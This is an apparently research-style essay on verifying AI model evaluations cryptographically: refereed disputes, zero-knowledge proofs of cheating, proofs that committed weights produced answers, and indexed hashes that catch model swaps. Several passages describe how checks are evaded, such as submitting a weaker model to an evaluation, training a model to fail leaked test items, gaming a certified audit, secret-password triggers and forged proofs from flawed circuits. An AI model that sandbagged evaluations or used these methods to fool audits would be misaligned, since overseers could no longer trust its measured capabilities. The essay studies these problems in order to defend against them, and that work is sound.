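In the simplest version, the verifier draws random inputs and sends them to both provers, who report what each model predicts and what the true answers are. If their reports differ, the verifier runs a single experiment to check one disputed value, then accepts the rest of the report from whichever prover was right about that value.

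The verifier gets a model whose error rate is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model, plus η. The verifier chooses the margins ε and η, and this ε is unrelated to the deterrence factor. The verifier needs about (1 + 1/ε²)/η inputs, and the provers need the true answers to about 1 + 1/ε² of them. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that is about 10,100 inputs and 101 true answers, ignoring constant factors.

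If η is zero, the verifier has to choose correctly even between two models that differ on so few inputs that random sampling would miss the differences. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman give a method for sampling only from the inputs on which the models differ. The verifier still checks one value, while with a single prover it would have to check almost every possible input. The provers may need exponential time, and a lower bound shows that no general method can avoid this.

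These protocols would not suit the official test because both provers see the inputs, so the company would see the test items. The panel could use the same rule for items the institute had already retired. If each side submitted a list of which answers were correct, the panel could check one disputed answer and accept the winner's whole list. But a single clerical error could then make an honest party lose the case, so if only a few answers were disputed, checking them all would be fairer.

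### What the disputed step reveals

A dispute over the real run needs a second computer that is allowed to hold both the model's weights and the test items. Yao and colleagues limit TAO to open models and to private models that authorised checkers can rerun. In a confidential test, the two computers could be enclaves from different chip makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. If their results differed, the panel could find the first step where they disagreed and check it without deciding which chip maker to trust.

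During the search the panel sees only hashes, but it needs some of the data to check the last step. In Nehab and Teixeira's version, it receives every number that the step reads or overwrites, along with the neighbouring hashes. If the step is one multiplication and addition, the panel sees one weight, one activation (a number the model computed from the test item) and a running total. Revealing one weight out of 7 billion is a negligible loss. But the neighbouring hashes would reveal more unless the parties salted each number, since a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values.

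A whole operator reveals much more. A matrix of 4,096 by 14,336, typical of a model with 8 billion parameters, contains 58.7 million weights, or 0.7% of the model. The activations can also reveal the test item. At the start of the model they are a numerical code for each token, so anyone with the model's code table can read the text. Someone who controlled one of the two computers could choose which operator the panel saw by agreeing with every operator before it and then objecting. About 140 such disputes would cover the entire model, so the penalty for a false objection must exceed the value of the weights it exposes.

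Arun and colleagues point out that the referee can split an operator into smaller ones and continue the search. For this matrix and an item of 80 tokens, 33 more questions would narrow the dispute to a single multiplication. This search works only if the operators are reproducible. If results only have to match within a tolerance, honest chips may add the products in different orders, so their running totals can't be compared step by step and the panel has to see the whole operator. When the weights are secret, avoiding that disclosure is a good reason to accept the slower, reproducible arithmetic.

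A zero-knowledge proof could hide even the last few numbers. The enclave running the company's model would prove that the disputed step leads from the agreed root to the root it claimed, without revealing the weight or the activation. The proof would cover one multiplication, one addition and roughly 130 hashes, instead of 10^15 operations. If the enclave produced no valid proof within the agreed time, the panel would reject its result.

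## Zero-knowledge proofs that a rule was broken

The institute can't show the panel its test items, but it can prove facts about them in zero knowledge, and such a proof can serve as a certificate of cheating.

### The form of the proof

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the claim behind a zero-knowledge proof as

C(x, w) = y

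Here C is a calculation that consists of additions and multiplications, x is public, w is the witness and y is the result, in this case "true". The prover shows that it has a w that makes C come out true, and keeps w to itself. For an accusation of cheating, the parts are:

- x, the public part: the commitments the parties made before the test and the messages the accused signed.
- w, the witness: the accuser's secret data, such as the answer key and the salts.
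- C, the test of guilt: a calculation that returns "true" only if a party that followed the rules could not have signed those messages.

The last part is easiest to write when the rules allow only one correct message. C then computes the message an honest party would have signed and compares it with the one the accused signed.

### Re-marking 1,000 hidden answers

Suppose the company and the institute run a second test with 1,000 multiple-choice items. Their agreement bars the sale of any model that scores 0.70 or more. The company supplies software that answers the items inside an enclave, marks the answers and signs the results with the company's key. The institute receives the answers but the company does not. The signed score is 0.62, so the company may sell the model. The institute then marks the same answers itself and gets 0.81.

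Before the test, both sides signed the root of a Merkle tree over the items. Leaf i contains the session number, i, the correct answer, a hash of the salted question and another salt. During the test, the company's software built a second tree over the model's answers, signed its root and gave the institute the salts.

The panel can check the signatures, the session numbers and the signed score of 0.62 by itself. The circuit has to check the rest:

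1. The correct answers, salts and question hashes in the witness produce the root of the item tree.
2. The model's answers and their salts produce the root that the company signed.
3. Leaf i of each tree contains the number i and the right session number, so the circuit compares each answer with its own item and counts it once.
4. The agreed marking rule gives each answer a mark of 0 or 1.
5. The marks add up to 810.

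The panel learns that the score was 810 out of 1,000, not 0.62, and nothing else about the test. If the exact score is sensitive, the circuit can confirm that the total is at least 700 without revealing it. The calculation uses a hash of each question instead of its wording.

Most of the circuit's gates are used for hashing. The two trees need about 4,000 hashes at roughly 25,000 to 50,000 gates each, which comes to 100 to 200 million gates. The marking adds a few thousand gates.

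A hash reduces long inputs to 256 bits, so many different answer keys must share the same root, although nobody can find two that do. The statement "some answer key with this root gives 810" could therefore be true of an honest company. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) distinguishes proving that a statement is true from proving that one *knows* a witness for it. The agreement has to require the second kind, a proof of knowledge. To frame an honest company, the institute would then have to find a second answer key with the same root, forge the company's signature or break the proof system.

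### Convincing people who were not in the room

Some zero-knowledge proofs convince only the person they were made for. In the original kind, the verifier asks the prover random questions. Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate this with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob checks that the totals are equal. The marbles already in the buckets hide how many came from the bags.

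They designed the method for disarmament, where an inspector has to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built. Their later article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, stresses that the equipment never measures the sensitive information, so nobody has to hide it afterwards. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give the steps for comparing a warhead with a reference item:

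1. The host secretly exposes two films with a negative image of the reference item and seals them in envelopes.
2. The inspector decides at random which envelope goes behind which object.
3. Radiation passes through each object and adds its positive image to the negative.
4. If the images match, both films come out a flat grey.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare a matching negative for it, but would have to guess which envelope the inspector will put behind the fake. Each round catches the cheating host half the time, so five rounds catch the host about 97% of the time. If the host presents 25 warheads and one is fake, a single pass with 26 negatives catches the host 96% of the time.

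The method works on real objects. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) thought that tracking the reference item between inspections would be a significant burden but saw value in the last-minute random choice.

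That choice is also why the proof convinces only the inspector, who knows the assignment was random because the inspector made it. Another state that receives the grey films can't rule out that the host and the inspector agreed on the assignment beforehand, which would have let a fake produce the same films. Cryptographers use this possibility to define zero knowledge. If someone without the secret could invent a realistic record of the conversation, by choosing the questions first and fitting the answers to them, then the record can't contain anything about the secret. Such a record can't persuade an outsider either, so the proof is called deniable.

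This is good enough for an inspection between two states, each of which mainly has to satisfy itself. A failed inspection is more awkward because the films then show a leftover image, which reveals something about the design and can also appear when an honest host misaligns an object.

The institute needs a proof that it can hand to others to check. If the panel acted as the verifier and asked its own random questions, an appeal body, or an ally deciding whether to join sanctions, would have to repeat the exercise, and the institute would have to cooperate each time. The usual solution is the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's questions with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far and produces a single file that anyone can check. The prover can't choose the questions first and fit its messages to them, because any change to the messages changes the questions. Scaramuzza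 and colleagues note that the security argument usually treats the hash function as perfectly random, which is an idealisation.

A prover working alone can also retry in private until a false proof passes. Five rounds are persuasive in person, but a cheating prover with a computer would pass all five after 32 attempts on average. A transferable proof therefore needs an error probability small enough to make retrying impractical, typically around 2^−128.

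Deniable proofs would still be useful if the institute wanted to settle quietly. It could prove its case to the company in a live session without giving the company evidence that would convince a newspaper.

### Proofs that software has a flaw

Researchers who find security flaws have a similar problem. If they publish the details, attackers can use them, but if they tell only the vendor, the vendor can ignore the report. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded work on zero-knowledge proofs for such cases through its SIEVE programme. One result, *Cheesecloth* (2023), turns a program and a secret input that triggers a flaw into a statement a proof system can handle. It was used on vulnerabilities in real software, but with an interactive protocol, so the proofs convince only the verifier that takes part. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*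 (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) showed that such proofs are also practical for compiled programs whose source code the prover doesn't have.

Google's quantum computing group published a transferable proof in March 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, wanted to warn that a quantum computer could break the signatures behind Bitcoin with fewer resources than experts had thought, but without publishing the attack. They released a hash of their secret quantum circuit and a proof that a public program had tested it. The program does four things:

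1. It hashes the circuit and publishes the hash.
2. It derives 9,024 test inputs from the circuit itself, so that the prover can't pick convenient ones.
3. It simulates the circuit on each input and checks the result.
4. It confirms that the circuit stays within the claimed limits, for example 1,175 quantum bits.

A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^−130. Babbush and colleagues believe earlier researchers had tried the technique only on flaws that were already public.

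The proof kept the circuit secret but revealed to rivals what was achievable. According to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), others matched and improved on the hidden design within about two months. Test items are safer in this respect because nobody can reconstruct 1,000 questions from a score.

The proof could also be forged. Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's original verifier accepted. It claimed that a circuit used none of the most resource-intensive quantum operations, when the circuit used almost 6 million. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the cryptography was sound, but mistakes in the checking program let a dishonest circuit hide the resources it used. Google corrected the program, and its scientific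 results stand. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute trust" from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

### How a valid proof could convict an honest company

If the institute's marking circuit had a mistake of that kind, the panel could receive a valid proof against a company that had done nothing wrong. Suppose the circuit left out check 3, which covers item numbers. The model got 620 answers right, and the company honestly reported 0.62. The institute could drop 190 of the wrong answers from the calculation and enter 190 of the right ones twice, making the total 810 right answers. Cryptographers call such a circuit under-constrained, because it accepts witnesses that the rules were meant to exclude.

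The underlying proof system can also have flaws. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes several in SP1, the system Google used, that could have let a malicious prover produce invalid proofs before the developer fixed them. Outside review can help find such flaws. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) reports that the firm spent 4.6 weeks reviewing Longfellow, a proof system from Google, and found 13 issues, two of which it rated high severity. But a review can miss things, so the panel should also require two proofs, made with circuits and proof systems that separate teams wrote. The institute would then need a flaw in both to pass off a false accusation. Each state could also pay its own experts to try to frame an honest party in a trial run before the agreement takes effect.

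The setup can also make forgery possible. Some proof systems, including Groth16, which Google used for the final step, rely on public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who keeps those numbers, known as toxic waste, can forge proofs of false statements. If the institute's state ran the setup alone, the company would have no protection against forged proofs. The two states and the adjudicator can instead generate the parameters together using multi-party computation, so that a forger would need the secret numbers of all three. A "transparent" proof system avoids the problem because it has no secret setup.

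Transparent systems may also stay secure for longer. Babbush and colleagues point out that a large quantum computer could recover the toxic waste of some systems from the public parameters, and could forge their own proof too. No such machine exists yet, so the panel should record the date it receives each proof. But the transparent proofs of at least one popular system, SP1, don't currently hide the witness fully, which is why Google wrapped them in Groth16.

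Careless deployment has already cost money. Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that a thief took 2.9 ETH from Veil Cash, a cryptocurrency service, and that FoomCash lost $2.26 million to the same flaw a few days later. In both cases the mathematics was sound, but the developers had never finished the deployment. Balan and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs, unlike digital signatures, have no widely adopted standard, which is another reason to specify the exact software and settings in the agreement.

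With the company's stolen signing key, the institute would need none of this. It could invent a set of answers with 810 correct, sign its root and make a valid proof about a fake record. No proof system can prevent this, because the signature is valid. The best protection is probably to deposit the signed roots and the signed score with the adjudicator on the day of the test and give the company a short period, say two days, to object. A key stolen months later would then be useless. To guard against theft before the test, the company can use a new key for each session and keep it in tamper-resistant hardware.

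The two sides may also disagree about the marking rule without either cheating. Suppose the model replied "B or C" to 190 items where the correct answer was B. The company's software marked these wrong and the institute marked them right, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.62 and 0.81. To prevent this, both sides should sign the hash of an exact marking program before the test, along with sample answers and their marks, and the circuit should implement that program. This is simple for multiple-choice items. If human experts mark essays, the proof can only show that the marks they signed add up to 810. If another language model does the marking, the proof has to cover running that model, which takes far more computation.

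### Secret evidence in criminal trials

A company shown to have broken a rule in this way would never see the evidence against it. Criminal courts face the same problem when police collect evidence with secret software. Disclosing the software would make it less effective, but defendants have a right to examine and challenge how the police obtained the evidence. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding a zero-knowledge mechanism to such software, so that the police could answer a defence expert's challenges, and the expert could verify the answers, while the software stayed secret. The paper includes a proof of concept to show that this is technically feasible. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes similar uses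 in business negotiations and in regulators' own algorithms.

Rebecca Wexler, a co-author of both papers, is among those who have made a strong legal case against secret methods. In *Law Enforcement Privilege*, Wexler (2025) writes, "You can't question a secret you haven't been told." Over 40 years, American federal opinions have cited the privilege, which protects police methods, more than 1,100 times. For over a decade, police used it to hide Stingrays, devices that trick nearby phones into giving up information. Officers lied about the technology in court, and some prosecutors dropped cases rather than explain it. The secret came out because a defendant without a lawyer spent years in prison researching it.

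Wexler's argument applies to zero-knowledge proofs, though her article isn't about them. A proof can settle only a question that someone thought to ask, and nobody would have asked whether a Stingray was involved without knowing that Stingrays existed. Courts might also accept secrecy more readily once a technical substitute for disclosure is available. Bitan and colleagues themselves discuss how the mechanism's existence could affect cases in which nobody uses it.

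Supporters reply that a trial can be fair and still protect secrets. A talk on the two papers, announced by Aarhus University, argued that cryptography lets a legal process respect everyone's rights and lets courts decide exactly what information each party receives. This argument is most convincing when the charge is narrow. In the re-marking case, the company can inspect the circuit, the marking program, the setup and the signatures, which are nearly everything that matters. Even a mistake in the answer key wouldn't help the company, because both scores depend on the same key. If the charge were that the test had been unfair, the company would need to explore the items freely, and a proof would be a poor substitute for that access.

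Wexler suggests that judges look at how carefully the police guarded a method before the dispute, and normally order disclosure if a court order can protect it at least as well. A panel could apply the same test to the institute. If the institute had already shown its items to a dozen contractors, it would have little reason to refuse to show them to one expert under equally strict conditions.

### What the accuser's secrets can show

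The institute could prove that the score was false because it had the answer key, the model's answers and all the salts. If it had lost the salts, it could not have proved this. The company could not have made the same proof, since it had neither the key nor the answers. If the company suspected the institute of altering an item, it would have only a root, and could only demand that the institute prove the item still matches that root.

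For the same reason, the institute cannot prove the original accusation, that the company submitted a weaker model. If the software marked a weaker model's answers correctly, the model would pass every check in the circuit, and the institute's total would match the signed score. The evidence of a swap is in the weights, so the agreement would have to require the company to prove its innocence by showing that the committed weights produced the signed answers.

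## Proving that a different model was tested

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score was the second highest on the leaderboard, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version whose weights Meta had published. LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta answered that it often tries out custom variants and that its announcement had labelled this one experimental. When the published version went through the same voting, it ranked 32nd.

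The two sides agreed on which model had run and disagreed only about whether Meta had disclosed it properly. Anyone could also download the published weights and compare. In the invented case, by contrast, the company denies any switch, and only it holds the weights that would show one. The institute can either demand proof from the company afterwards or set up the test so that a switch leaves evidence.

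### Proving the answers on demand

Suppose the agreement obliges the company to show, whenever the panel asks, that its committed weights produced a signed answer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes this kind of claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, W the weights, x the test item and F the exact calculation. The random seed r determines which of the possible next words is picked, and the company must not choose the seed. The weights are the witness, so only the company can make the proof.

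Until recently such proofs worked only for small models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the largest model in a 2024 framework by South and colleagues at 250,000 parameters. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, reached 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per pass through the model. Solberg's own system, Sable, and Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes for comparison, went well beyond this in 2026:

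| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion) |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Covers by default | The whole reply | One token |

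Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it does less work per token than its size suggests. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a partial proof for a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. The proof covers five of the 163 pieces of the computation, two fixed and three chosen at random, and took 1,259 seconds for a text of at most eight tokens. A company that falsified only one piece, other than the two fixed ones, would have about a 2% chance of being caught, but substituting a different model should affect nearly every piece.

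Making a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a server needs to read the prompt. These multiples are large, but far below the usual early 2025 estimate of 10,000 or more. At FlashProve's speed, proving one-token answers to 1,000 items of 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor and produce about 19 gigabytes of proofs, which is manageable for a state that cares about the result.

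As it stands, Sable isn't suitable for the company's model because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them entirely.

The company also needs the test item to make the proof. It has already received the 50 questions that the institute sent to the public service. For the official test, the institute would have to give the company a random sample of items and retire them. If the company had used a weaker model on 5% of the 1,000 items, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 93%. In both cases, the proof would have to refer to the item by its hash, because the panel isn't allowed to read the item.

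Alternatively, the enclave that held both secrets could make the proofs. The parties would then have to trust the chip to keep the secrets, but not to report the result correctly. Even someone with a stolen chip key couldn't forge a proof.

### When an honest company can't produce the proof

Proofs of this kind need exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. The replacement behaves slightly differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

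Using the whole-number version may hardly change total scores. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two other models, both from the Qwen3 family, came within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two benchmarks. But the panel wants a proof of each signed answer. If the company had honestly run the original model, it could not prove the answers on which the two versions differ, so it would look guilty. The simplest solution is for the company to commit to, test and sell the whole-number version.

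Song tries to avoid the replacement by having the provider run its model normally and record intermediate values. The provider then proves that a random sample of the calculations was correct to within the rounding error its chips are allowed to make. This gives a looser guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Tightening both limits to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. The design is aimed at providers who save money by serving a cheaper model, and it probably works against them. A few words can change a test score, so a dispute about one needs a stricter guarantee. The design is also at an early stage, and the main proof Song reports is for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

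Even a perfect proof that a model produced the answers doesn't show where its weights came from. The developer might have trained a weak model for the test and committed to it from the start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove how a model was trained. The developer would commit to its training data, starting weights and model design before training, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't fabricate a training run. An auditor would challenge random steps, and the developer would prove them in zero knowledge, using the same arithmetic the chips performed.

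They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and would add 2–10% to the cost of a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has measured this added cost on a full run, and they list 13 open problems. The plan also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, and reinforcement learning, both of which are very important for current models. Existing proofs of training are much more limited. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and its proving times are sums of separate measurements of each operation on artificial data.

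All these methods depend on the company's cooperation. If the company produces no proof, the institute still has no certificate of cheating, and the panel must decide what to infer from the refusal, as international tribunals sometimes must.

### Checking the weights during the test

The test can produce a certificate if it runs as a PVC protocol whose circuit compares the weights with the company's commitment. The obvious way to compare them is to hash the weights again inside the circuit, but ordinary hash functions need many gates, with SHA3-256 using about 35 AND gates for every bit it hashes.

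Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, reduced this to about half a gate per bit. They observed that a hash which catches every substitution is wasteful in a protocol that only promises to catch cheating some of the time. Their replacement, an *indexed hash function*, takes an extra input called the index, which the evaluator chooses:

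1. Before the test, the company hashes its weights under every possible index, together with a salt. It signs the whole list and sends it to the institute. With 34,080 indices the list takes up 1.09 megabytes.
2. During the test, the institute secretly picks one index at random and enters it into the circuit.
3. The circuit hashes the weights that the company has actually entered, using that index, and gives the result to the institute.
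4. The institute compares the result with the entry in the signed list.

The hash has to be easy to compute, but different weights must give different results for about half of the indices. The circuit cuts the weights into blocks of up to 1,024 bits, XORs each block with a random-looking mask derived from the index, and joins neighbouring bits with AND gates. It then combines the results into one bit per block and applies an ordinary hash to the resulting, much shorter string.

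A block of only two bits shows why the index matters. Suppose that the company committed to the bits 10 but enters 11:

| Mask | 10 ⊕ mask | AND | 11 ⊕ mask | AND | Switch detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 | Yes |
| 01 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 | 00 | 0 | 01 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 01 | 0 | 00 | 0 | No |

The company has to enter its weights without knowing the mask, so it is caught half the time if it enters a different model. Changing one bit is as likely to be caught as replacing the whole model. This is useful because, as Agrawal and colleagues show, changing a single parameter can turn a fair model into an unfair one.

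With longer blocks and a manageable list, the probability of catching a switch can come close to 1/2 but not reach it. The settings used in the experiments guarantee 3/8. This falls to 3/16 if the company may have cheated when it made the list, for instance by filling half of it with hashes of one model and half with another's. Even 3/16 may be enough to deter cheating. If honesty is worth 0 to the company and a successful switch is worth 10, the penalty for exposure has to be more than about 43 to deter a switch.

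The certificate consists of the signed list and a signed statement of the index and the mismatched hash. It reveals nothing about the weights. If the company uses a new signing key for each model, the institute can't make a false certificate without forging the company's signature. The company can't tell before signing whether it has been caught, because it receives only a salted hash of the statement. If it refuses to sign anything, the check returns "inconclusive".

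### How much the cheaper check saves

Agrawal and colleagues' main result is a check that runs 60 times faster than one with SHA3-256 and needs 36 times less communication. The 60-fold speedup is for an input of 2^30 bits (about a billion) and compares a measured 591 seconds with an extrapolated time for SHA3-256. On the largest input they timed with both methods, about 4 million bits, their check was 50 times faster.

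A trillion parameters of 16 bits each would be about 15,000 times the size of the largest input in the experiments. At the same speed, the check would take more than three months for a model of that size and about 17 hours for one with 7 billion parameters.

The saving may also matter less because the circuit has to run the model too. For a model with 7 billion parameters, hashing the weights with SHA3-256 would take about 3.9 trillion AND gates, while processing a single token takes roughly 1.75 trillion. The ordinary hash therefore adds as much work as two or three tokens, in a test of many thousands. The indexed hash is more useful for a small model that makes one prediction at a time. Agrawal and colleagues had services based on such models in mind, such as one that gives personal advice on diet or exercise.

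### Opening a random path through the computation

A full proof covers every step of a computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a few steps. The company commits to its weights before the test, as before. For each answer, it also commits to the execution trace, which is the list of all the numbers (called activations) that the model computed on the way. The checker then picks one number in the output at random, and the company opens it along with the weights and earlier activations that produced it. The checker verifies the formula

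aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where aⱼ is the chosen activation, the aᵢ are those that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. Then the checker picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input. Checking isolated numbers would be less effective, since two related models often differ only in their later layers.

The method relies on an assumption that models which answer differently also differ inside, in enough places for a random path to notice. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on two pairs of models:

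- *ResNet-18, an image classifier.* They trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then showed both of them 3,522 pictures of dogs. Both classified dogs well. But on all 176,100 random paths, the second copy's activations failed to fit the first copy's weights, with an average discrepancy of at least 0.070.
- *Llama-2-7B.* They compared the basic model with the version tuned for chat, on 25 short texts. The average discrepancy grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

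They also tried to forge a trace for Llama-2-7B by adjusting the activations until they seemed to fit. In about 3.5 million path checks, the discrepancy never fell below 0.373.

Committing to a trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's computation on the same computer. The new proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's, but it takes only 12 milliseconds to check.

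The speed comes from proving much less. The evidence covers only a company that runs another model and honestly records what that model did. A company could instead build a trace that concentrates the falsification in one number. A single path would then find it with a probability of at most 1/N, where N is the width of the widest layer. Llama-2-7B has layers at least 4,096 numbers wide, so the chance is below 0.03%. Checking more paths would raise the chance, but each one makes the proof longer.

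Each proof also compromises secrecy, because the company reveals real weights and activations. About half of each proof consists of weights, so about 8,000 proofs could reveal a 7-billion-parameter model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof of the path alone, which should still take much less work than proving the whole computation.

### Whether statistical evidence can convict

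Defamation-freeness requires that an accuser have practically no chance of framing an honest party, whatever the accuser tries. Two honest runs of the same model can differ slightly because of rounding, so any check that compares activations needs a tolerance. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a very strict tolerance may reject honest results.

Substituting a different model can change the outputs far more than honest variation in how the same model is run. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) compared models by the raw scores they give to every possible next token. When they ran the same model with different batch sizes, the total difference was at most 10.9. After a single step of further training on one text, it was at least 471. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, which seems to leave a comfortable margin.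 But they varied only the batch size, and an honest company using a new type of chip might see larger differences. Their method also needs public weights, or someone trusted to compute the reference scores.

More experiments can't close this gap entirely. If n independent honest trials produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Song reports no false alarms in 1.85 million checks of matrix multiplications. This is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6 in a million, while cryptographers usually want something like 2^−128. A dishonest institute could also search for a false alarm and show the panel only that one. If one honest answer in a million fails the check, an institute that sends a million questions has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure.

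The tolerance causes this difficulty, not the random sampling. If both sides agree on exact arithmetic, an honest activation fits the formula exactly, and a signed activation that doesn't fit proves that the trace is false. Sampling then affects only how often a cheater is caught. Where exact arithmetic is too slow for the whole test, the panel should not convict on a statistical mismatch alone, but a mismatch could justify a closer look, such as a full proof of the suspicious answer or a bisection in reproducible arithmetic.

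### A valid certificate for a deceptive model

Proving that the right model took the test doesn't guarantee that the test measured what it was supposed to. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that could earn a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind.

Their example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer knows the audit cases in advance, so it adds them to its training data with the correct decisions and surrounds each one with almost identical cases marked "deny". A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, learns from this data to get the audit cases right and deny nearly everything else. The insurer commits to this tree, trains it exactly as the rules demand and uses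 it for its customers, so every statement in its proofs is true and the proofs are valid.

Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't reliably expose the trick, because the insurer can add extra copies of the audit cases until standard statistical tests find no difference. The attack can work even if the insurer knows only part of the audit set. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary, so it isn't clear how well the attack would work on a large language model. Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them because they allow public audit data.

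In the invented case, the company wants a low score, so it would do the reverse. With a leaked copy of the items, it could train its model to fail those 1,000 questions and answer similar ones well. The tested model and the sold model would be identical, so none of the methods above would detect the cheating, and only fresh questions would reveal it.

Luck and colleagues therefore define a secure certificate by how the model performs on the whole population of possible questions, instead of on one list. To meet the definition, the parties have to act in a fixed order. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws new questions at random, and only after that does the developer prove its result. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ a margin for chance. The auditor accepts if the measured error rate is at most t + δ. A model that passes then has a true error rate of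 at most t + 2δ, except with probability

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of questions. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is below 0.001. With only 1,000 questions, the same confidence requires a margin of about 6 points. The company's measured score of 12% would therefore be compatible with a true score of up to about 18%, which is still below the limit of 20%.

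This calculation holds only if the questions are a random sample that the company couldn't have seen. The institute could write a bank of perhaps 20,000 questions, commit to it, and have 1,000 selected at random after the company has committed to its weights. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the rules, but a dishonest institute could pick the questions that suit it, so the two sides should generate the random numbers together. The guarantee also covers only questions in the bank, so it doesn't protect against a model that responds to a secret password.

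## Evidence that test items leaked or weights were copied

A party that copies a secret and uses it later sends no false message. Suppose the company in the invented case keeps the 50 items that the institute sent to the company's public service and trains its next model on them. Its commitments still match its weights, its signed answers are the ones the model gave, and replaying the test reveals no wrong step. The agreement could require the company to sign a promise not to train on the items, but only records of its training could show that it broke the promise. Copying takes nothing away from the institute that it could notice was missing, so it can only examine the new model's behavior and try to work out what caused it.

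### Claude and the Copenhagen team

A dispute in autumn 2026 depended on this kind of inference. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system, called ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. Part of ART resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic wrote that the agents had worked with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

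The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and published nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

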